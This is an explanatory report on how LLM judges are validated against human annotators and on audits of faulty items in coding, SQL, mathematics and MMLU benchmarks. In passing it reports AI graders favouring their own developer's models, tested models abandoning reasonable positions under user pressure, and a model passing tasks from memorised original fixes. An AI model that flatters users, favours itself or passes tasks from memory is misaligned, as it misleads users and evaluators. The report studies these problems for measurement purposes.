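For LLM judges, the standard goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in both orders, and a contradiction between its two verdicts counted as a tie. These are the agreement rates for the first part of each question:

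| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Their better-known result leaves out about a third of the comparisons, probably the closest ones. Agreement also depended on which models were being compared. With ties excluded, it ranged from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An average over all pairs is therefore a poor guide to agreement on closely matched models, where benchmark results matter most.

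The result also depends on the measure used. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applied Krippendorff's alpha to MT-Bench. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, so GPT-4 agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Part of that gap may come from ties, because the paper's raw agreement rate between people (82.7%) is close to the 2023 figure without ties, while its rate between GPT-4 and people (67.1%) is close to the 2023 figure with ties.

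OpenAI made a similar comparison for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts from each task's occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, for the 220 public tasks.

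A verdict was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie counted as half an agreement. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% under this formula, so the five-point gap is larger than it looks. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above 50%, about three quarters of the 20.8 points that a second expert gains. The average leaves out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably, such as those that need internet access.

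The automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to judges' tendency to favour their own responses. GDPval compares OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, so the grader is least reliable where bias would most distort the comparison. OpenAI still recommends human experts for GDPval and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute, which seems right given these figures.

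### A clear task and an unclear one

How much people agree with each other can depend on how clear the task is, and this affects the standard a grader is held to more than the grader's quality does. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how large the effect is.

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, tested models on written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. A Brazilian model called Sabiá-4 split each official answer into separate criteria, then judged whether a response met each one. To check the judge, two people applied the same criteria to five models' answers to 11 questions, which gave 200 verdicts each:

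| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| First reviewer and judge | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Second reviewer and judge | 87.0% | 0.64 |

The paper describes the judge's agreement with the reviewers as "substantial", a conventional label for kappas in this range. However, the judge agreed with the reviewers less often than they agreed with each other. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 criteria, while the judge disagreed with one reviewer on 21 and the other on 26.

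When three graders give pass-or-fail verdicts, any disagreement leaves exactly one of them alone, so the number of times each grader was alone can be calculated from these three counts. The judge was alone on 18 criteria, the second reviewer on 8 and the first reviewer on 3. The two reviewers agreed on 189 criteria, and the judge contradicted them on 18 of these, or 9.5%, with a Wilson interval of 6% to 15%. The real uncertainty is larger because the criteria came from only 11 questions.

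Most of the judge's errors were false acceptances. Santos and colleagues think that when a benchmark ranks models, it is better for the judge to be too lenient than too strict. It isn't clear why, since false acceptances shrink the score differences between models that a ranking depends on.

The second benchmark tests whether models abandon a reasonable position when a user challenges it with a philosophical argument, such as the claim that a language model has no stable self and so cannot have lasting commitments. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used GPT-4o to compare each answer given under pressure with the tested model's original answer and classify whether the model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. The main score combined the last two categories.

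On 152 answers, the judge, GPT-4o, and a human annotator agreed 77.6% of the time on whether the model had given in at all, with a kappa of 0.514. Two people independently labelled 30 of the answers, and their kappa was only 0.395. On the same 30 answers, the judge's kappa with the people was between 0.405 and 0.469. GPT-4o therefore agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other, a standard that Sabiá-4 fails despite having higher kappas.

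The judge meets the standard because the people often disagreed with each other, giving different verdicts on 9 of the 30 answers (30%, with an interval of 17% to 48%). Au and Noronha attribute most of the judge's errors to ambiguity about what counts as partly giving in. They also acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish a model that changes its position from one that keeps its position but adds qualifications.

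This ambiguity affects nearly everything the benchmark reports. Depending on the model, 23.3% to 86.7% of answers gave in at least partly, but no model gave in fully in more than 12.2%. Most of each score therefore comes from answers that gave in only partly, the category that people found hard to apply. Matching human agreement shows that the judge is about as good as a person at this task, but people don't apply the rubric reliably enough either. The rubric needs fixing first, for example by giving qualifications and changes of position separate labels.

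### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two agreement rates by eye takes no account of chance, and "about as well" can mean almost anything. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the comparison with a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people, who label the same random sample of responses, usually 50 to 100. For categories such as pass and fail, the steps are:

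1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each response, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the annotator who was left out.
3. Record which of the two shares is higher, or that they are tied.
4. Calculate the difference between the share of responses on which the left-out annotator did better and the share on which the judge did better. Test whether this difference is significantly below a margin, ε.
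5. If it is, the judge beats that annotator. Repeat the steps for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For step 4, each response gets a value of 1 if the annotator did better, −1 if the judge did and 0 for a tie. With n responses, the test statistic is

t = (mean value − ε) / (standard deviation / √n),

and a sufficiently negative t means that the judge beats the annotator.

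The *BLUEX v2* counts show how the test works and how much its result depends on ε, although two annotators are fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. When the first reviewer is left out, the test compares that reviewer and the judge with the second. The first reviewer matched the second on 18 criteria where the judge didn't, and the judge matched the second on 3 where the first reviewer didn't, so the mean value is (18 − 3)/200 = 0.075. When the second reviewer is left out, it is (18 − 8)/200 = 0.05. If ε is 0.2, t is below −5 in both cases and the judge beats both reviewers. If ε is 0.1, t is −1.1 and −2.0, and the judge beats neither after the correction.

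### How to choose the margin, and what it allows

The margin, ε, exists because researchers may accept a judge that is slightly worse than a person but costs much less. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and because they are more reliable. The paper recommends smaller margins when annotators agree poorly.

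These values come partly from trying many margins on ten datasets. With margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with margins below 0.05, nearly every model failed. These results show which margins let the test distinguish between models, but not how much error a study can tolerate. Researchers can use any value they can justify, according to the paper.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is possible to work out what a margin means as an error rate. Suppose that there are three annotators, who all err at the rate e, and that all errors are independent. Whenever the two remaining annotators disagree with each other, the response is a tie, because either verdict matches one of them. With ties counted as 0, the expected mean value over all responses is (1 − 2e)(j − e). In a large enough sample, the judge therefore passes if

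j < e + ε / (1 − 2e).

This gives the following limits on the judge's error rate:

| Error rate of each person | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 35% |
| 18% | 26% | 34% | 49% |

With the margin (ε) suggested for experts, a judge that is wrong on nearly a quarter of responses could replace experts who are wrong on 3%. A small sample makes the test stricter, because the judge's error rate has to be far enough below the limit to rule out chance. Even so, a judge with a 15% error rate would have a better than even chance of passing with 100 responses. If people err on 18% of responses, a judge that is hardly better than a coin toss could pass with an ε of 0.2. A benchmark study that uses this test should probably choose a much smaller ε than those suggested and also report the judge's error rate.

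Unbalanced labels can distort this test, just as they distort percent agreement. If 90% of responses are correct, a grader that marks every response correct would easily pass the test against experts with an ε of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of rated summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and the only model that passed on this criterion was Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly top scores. Across all four criteria, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Their remedy is to give more weight to responses with rare labels.

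The test is still harder to pass than a loose comparison of averages. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on the ten datasets, using the suggested margins. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to match people, none of the six passed with a plain prompt, and GPT-4o did not beat any of the three annotators. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on shape. A judge therefore needs a separate test for each criterion it applies.

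### A test that doesn't need shared annotators

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label the whole sample. Many datasets don't meet this requirement, because crowdworkers come and go and an expert may have time for only a few long documents. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new version of the test without this requirement. Each response still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone, and the researchers don't need to know who gave which label.

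The new test measures how agreement among human labels changes when the judge's label replaces one of them. It draws a new sample of responses from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels at random for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per response with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this process several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a small margin.

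The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus the human panel's alpha. If the human panel's alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.67. If it is 0.90, the mixed panel's alpha can fall only to 0.89. The margin therefore shrinks as human agreement rises, whereas the older test suggests its largest margin for experts.

The two tests allow very different judge error rates. Assume again that errors are independent, and that half the responses are correct. If people have error rate e and the judge has error rate j, the human panel's alpha is (1 − 2e)², and replacing one human label in three with the judge's lowers it by 4/3 × (1 − 2e)(j − e). For people with error rates of 3%, 10% and 18%, the newer test's default margin allows a judge error rate of about 4%, 13% and 25%. The older test, with an ε of 0.2, allows 24%, 35% and 49%. The newer test is the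 better choice for a benchmark with accurate annotators, even if the same people labelled everything.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations, where they knew the right labels. Judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. However, the simulations varied the accuracy gap between judges and people in steps, so these rates don't show how often the test passes a judge that is only slightly worse than people.

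The test on real data covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the alpha among people was 0.90 and no mixed panel got above 0.61.

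About 100 items were often enough, with a median of 111 needed among the models that passed with 300. An auditor can't know in advance whether a judge is one that would pass, and a failure with 100 items may just mean that the sample was too small.

Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a judge that guesses at random can pass when people hardly agree at all. In the simulations this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. That minimum rules out the cases where a random judge passed, but a task can meet it and still be unclear. The annotators in *Beyond Social Pressure* disagreed on almost a third of the answers, yet their kappa was 0.395, well above the minimum.

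A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a particular group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test drew labels from all annotators. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Testing groups separately is worthwhile when a benchmark is meant to reflect the views of different groups, but it requires at least three labels per response from each group.

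### Responses with more than one defensible verdict

All these comparisons assume that a person's label shows what that person thinks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that a person may consider two verdicts reasonable but have to choose one. They call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within one person, when an instruction such as "mark toxic answers" leaves room for interpretation.

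When people must choose one label, their choices don't show whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 40% of people label an answer toxic. Perhaps 40% find it clearly toxic and 60% clearly harmless, or perhaps 10% find it clearly toxic, 30% find it clearly harmless, and 60% could accept either label and pick one at random. The recorded labels are the same, but in the second case 70% of people would accept "toxic". A company that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the answer in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which case applies unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

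This can distort the choice of a judge, because people and models may resolve the same uncertainty differently. When a person and a judge could both accept either label, the person might usually choose "harmless" and the judge "toxic", so they would seem to disagree. A judge can also match people's forced choices without matching the range of labels they would accept.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for a single label (a forced choice) and also for every label that could reasonably apply. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. But when the comparison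 allowed several acceptable labels, Sonnet's filtering decisions matched people's 30% less consistently than those of Mistral Small, which had come seventh of eight on forced choices.

The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted another. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The experiment therefore shows that, under plausible assumptions, the usual comparison can lead researchers to pick a poor judge, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

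Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing uncertainty from the task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling people to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Otherwise, they recommend having people and judges mark every label they consider reasonable, then comparing how often each label was marked by people and by the judge. For a dataset that already has forced-choice labels, collecting both kinds of label for about 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments as having the full information. If that is impossible, comparing the whole spread of human labels with the judge's is usually better than comparing majority votes.

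The objection also applies to both replacement tests, which normally use one label from each person. It matters little for numerical answers with a reliable answer key, but much more for open-ended answers and for benchmarks that score harmfulness, flattery or a change of position.

### When the human labels are the worse ones

A judge can also disagree with people because they are wrong. If people err independently on 10% of responses, they agree with each other 82% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Judge–human agreement above human–human agreement may therefore mean that the judge is more accurate than a single person. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, which fits this pattern, but with so few votes the difference could also be chance.

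Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by showing people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The second figure is more informative, because a person can find a judgement reasonable and still disagree with it. But it may well be too high, since Schroeder and colleagues found that seeing a model's labels pulls people towards them. Showing some participants another person's judgement instead would have helped to separate real corrections from this effect.

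Data with known answers provide better evidence. One dataset in *ALTRA-TEST* consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles with established labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test therefore worked well here without using the right answers, although identifying a photograph is a much clearer task than grading an essay.

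Like any manual audit, these tests miss errors that the judge shares with the annotators. A judge can even pass because it makes the same mistakes as people, while a more accurate judge loses points for avoiding them.

Weak annotators also make the tests easier to pass. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a judge needed fewer responses to pass when the human labels were less accurate. Researchers could exploit this by hiring careless annotators and claiming that their judge outperformed them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the annotators, report how well they agreed with each other and publish the labels.

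If one expert is clearly more reliable than the available annotators, Calderon and colleagues suggest using the expert's labels as the reference. The test then checks whether the judge or a non-expert matches the expert more closely. This design is better for most benchmarks, as long as the non-experts are competent, because the goal is correct verdicts. If there are several experts, the auditor can have them settle their disagreements, then measure the error rates of the judge and an ordinary annotator against the settled labels. The annotator's own labels must not have contributed to the reference, or the annotator's error rate will look too low.

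## Large audits of test suites and answer keys

A grader that applies its answer key or tests perfectly still gives wrong scores if the key or tests contain errors. Audits of several of the best-known benchmarks report widely varying shares of faulty items. Much of the variation comes from how the auditors chose items and what they counted as a fault.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests that check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 of its tasks, and OpenAI removed those with problems.

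By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The auditors took 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The result was that 59.4% of the tasks had material faults. That is 82 tasks, and the published percentages imply this breakdown:

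- 49 had tests that insisted on one particular implementation.
- 26 had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- 7 had other faults.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task, taken from a bug report, was to make Pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this in the real project wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function of that name before it runs any tests. Because the name isn't in the task description, a model can solve the problem with a differently named function and still fail when the import causes an error.

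A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the second kind of fault. The original developer fixed three bugs in one function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models that correctly fixed the described bug often failed.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks.

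For tests that are too strict, the true rate may not be far above 16%, because if o3 solves a task almost every time, its tests can't be rejecting most correct solutions. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tests that are too lenient. They make a task easier to pass, so o3 would usually have solved it consistently and the task would not have been among the 138.

Even when tests are strict, consistent success is imperfect evidence that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, taken from the Django project, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks. The 31 tasks account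 for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted until July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

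- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis, and disagreements went to further review. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

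OpenAI's overall estimate, about 30%, lies between the two reviews' figures. OpenAI counted all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. If a tenth of them were broken, that would add about 45 tasks and raise the engineers' figure from 34% to 40%. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have reduced this uncertainty. If the engineers had read 60 of them and found them all sound, the upper limit on broken tasks would have been 5% of that group by the rule of three, or about 3% of the benchmark.

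The two reviews differed mainly over lenient tests. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This accounts for about 39 of the 49 tasks by which the reviews' totals differ. Without the lenient tests, the totals would be roughly 25% of tasks for the engineers and 23% for the agents.

An independent audit of the full set, described in an online discussion, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that were too narrow. This range leaves out lenient tests, which OpenAI's 30% includes. Without them, OpenAI's figures are close to the top of the range. Another independent auditor used Claude to check 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, and lenient tests cause few of those, so some of the 445 unflagged tasks probably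 have lenient tests.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but only 482 tasks remain after removing the 249 that the engineers judged broken. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain about 69 of these. In the other 36 or more, the model apparently met requirements that were missing, misleading or needlessly specific, either by guessing well or by remembering the original code. A published score therefore can't be corrected just by subtracting the broken tasks.

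OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It argues that both benchmarks are weak because of how they were built. Developers write tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions with each other, and don't intend them to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### A random sample from BIRD

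Estimating a whole benchmark's defect rate from either OpenAI audit requires assumptions about the tasks nobody reviewed. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by drawing a random sample from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The grader runs the model's query and passes it if its results match the reference query's.

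The researchers drew 200 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's public development set. Two PhD students independently checked whether each reference query answered its question, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 faulty tasks (34%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 41%). One question in their labelled data asked for the accounts of all clients who met certain conditions. Several accounts qualified, but the reference query returned only one, so a model that listed them all would fail.

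The interval covers only sampling uncertainty. Before the professors stepped in, the students disagreed on 41 of the 298 tasks in a larger set that includes the 200. Earlier audits of all or part of BIRD reported error rates from 6.9% to 52.8%, a range that Zhou and colleagues attribute to differences in methods and definitions. One question asks which school district has the highest average reading score, which could mean the district with the best single school or the one with the best average across its schools. An auditor who counts such ambiguities as faults will report a higher rate than one who accepts any defensible reading.

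*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research. FutureHouse found that 29% (±3.7 points) of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology answers directly conflicted with published evidence. Some of those answers may still be right, because published papers can be wrong or disagree with each other.

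BIRD's maintainers released a revised version in November 2025, after a review led by five PhD students and industry engineers. The revision changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks and left 47 unchanged. Zhou and colleagues then relabelled the same 200 tasks in the revised version and found about 69 faulty, judging by their published figures. The revision apparently failed to fix some of the tasks it changed and introduced new errors in others, although stricter relabelling could also explain part of this.

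### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks whether a model's answer matches the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The audit covered the whole benchmark, so the 42% is not extrapolated from a sample.

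In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Earlier estimates were much lower. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious.

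| Date | Method | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human second review of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Errors known but not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before the full human review | About 33% |
| June 2026 | Completed audit | 42% |

The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, so biased selection doesn't explain why it was so low. The reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Each problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and reviewers who read a solution without solving the problem themselves can easily overlook a small mistake. The benchmark also grew after 2024, and the later problems may have contained more errors.

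The low estimate of the error rate affected Epoch's conclusions about what AI models could solve. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the problems. It assumed that 10% of all problems had errors and concluded that about another 20% were probably too hard. If 42% of the problems had errors, faulty problems could account for all those the models seemed unable to solve.

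Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores rose across the board after the update, while model rankings stayed similar. This is what one would expect if most of the errors made a problem impossible to pass. FrontierMath answers are typically large numbers or complex expressions, so a model has almost no chance of matching a wrong one by accident. If a share d of the problems is faulty in this way, then

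raw score = (1 − d) × score on the sound problems.

Every model loses the same proportion of its score. The gaps between models shrink, but the order stays the same.

GPT-5 Pro's scores on Tier 4, the hardest set, allow a rough test of this formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems, or 13%, in the old version. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so d is 0.38 and the formula predicts a new score of 0.13 / 0.62 = 21%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* reports an actual score of 20%. The agreement is partly luck, because 20% of the 41 private problems is only eight, and two runs of the same model on the old version solved different problems.

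Scores on the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath can't be compared directly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1–3. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected tiers. Epoch fixed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the old tiers. If all 128 had been impossible to pass, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would mean it solved about 87% of the other 172. Some of the 128 were probably passable, so the real figure is likely lower, but much of the 37-point difference may come from the corrections.

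### Using models' answers to find faulty items

Reading every item is expensive, so some auditors first use models' answers to decide where to look. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a method from the statistics of school exams. They assumed that a single ability determines how well a model does on a benchmark. The chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty z is then

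1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

A model's chance of answering correctly should rise with its ability on every question. Models that get one question right should then be more likely to get any other right, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its correlations with other questions will be low or negative. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may test a different skill, so a person has to check.

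The researchers applied this method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by how suspicious their correlations were, and experts read the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. Because the experts read only the most suspicious questions, 84% is not the defect rate for the whole benchmark.

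One of the nine was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that another team had already revised. That team had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid, and the expert found 16 more using the new method. Many of GSM8K's faults came from a string match that extracted the last number in a response. For example, it rejected "$7.00" when the key was 7. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions by hand, they found about 30 invalid, 93% of them because of grading faults of this kind. The earlier team had counted only ambiguous questions and wrong keys, which largely explains its much lower rate.

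The correlations can also reveal a question that rewards misunderstanding. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a negative stereotype of a woman, using the slang term "bird" for her. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored higher than those that understood the request.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, which used a simpler signal of errors in the key, agreement among models. They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of those. Six of the 69 remain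 unresolved.

This signal is precise, but it would have missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected among the same questions. All 12 models disagreed with the original key on only the other 34.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of the total number of errors, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Unanimous opposition found 40% of the errors experts already knew about. If it also found 40% of all errors, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The total is probably higher, because experts and models both tend to catch obvious errors and can both miss obscure ones.

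### When defects change the ranking

In the MMLU preprint, all 12 models gave the right answer to 61 of the questions with wrong keys. Correcting those keys raises every model's score by 61/5,406, or 1.1 percentage points, so the ranking can't change. Only correcting errors on questions where the models gave different answers can change it, and a search for unanimous answers doesn't find those errors.

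*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a similar pattern with an AI auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing any of the tested models' answers. A second AI reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, then examined every flag. The questions came from three groups:

| Group | Questions audited | Keys that both reviewers rejected |
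|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models were wrong | 107 | 65 |
| All twelve models were right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Removing the 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models almost unchanged. Removing the 65 questions that every model got wrong was bound to raise all scores without affecting the order, whether or not their keys were faulty. The other 60 are a more meaningful test because removing them could have changed the order, but the only change was between two models that had been tied.

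Rankings are less stable when models have similar scores and a defect affects some more than others. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was third from last before the faulty questions were revised and second afterwards. Most strong models score close to 100% on this benchmark, so a few points can separate the top from the bottom. A string match that rejects one model's number format can easily lower that model's score by a few points. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified could have a similar effect, because they favour models that have memorised the original code.

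Zhou and colleagues calculated how large a lead on BIRD must be to survive the correction of its errors. They estimated that 564 of the 1,534 tasks in the revised version are faulty. Correcting one task can change the gap between two systems by at most two tasks, if one system gains a point and the other loses one. If every correction had this maximum effect, independently and in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change would be

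2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.1 percentage points.

A lead would then have to exceed 1.645 × 3.1 = 5.1 points to be reliable at the 95% level. None of the 20 systems below the leader is that far behind.

This is a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge, because top systems often give the same answer and gain or lose points together. If only a quarter of the corrections changed the gap, each by one task, the required lead would be about 1.3 points. Gaps between BIRD's top systems are typically 1 to 3 points, so some would be large enough and others wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that the corrections are random, but they may consistently favour one system. In an earlier audit that corrected tasks from BIRD and a similar benchmark, some systems moved by as many as nine places.

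### What AI auditors find and miss

Zhou and colleagues built a system called SALUS to find BIRD's errors without human labels. Four language models each write a query for every question, and the system compares the results with those of the reference query. It also applies 44 rules, such as checking that the query for a "how many" question counts something. A statistical model uses how often the rules agree to estimate how reliable each one is. The system then learns which of the four models to trust on which kinds of query.

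On the random sample of 200 tasks, the system flagged 62 of the 68 faulty ones and 15 of the 132 sound ones. Running it on all 1,534 tasks costs about $51. It flagged 42.8% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the estimated share of faulty tasks to 39%, with an interval of 33% to 45%. That interval is only about a point narrower than the one from the 200 hand labels alone, so the system's main advantage is that it identifies hundreds of probable errors for someone to fix.

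In the larger set of 298 labelled tasks, it caught 127 of 134 wrong queries and all 14 ambiguous questions, but only 4 of 7 cases where the data itself was inconsistent. One such question asks how many posts were created on a certain day, and two tables in the database give different numbers. If all four models use the same table as the reference query, their answers match and the inconsistency goes undetected.

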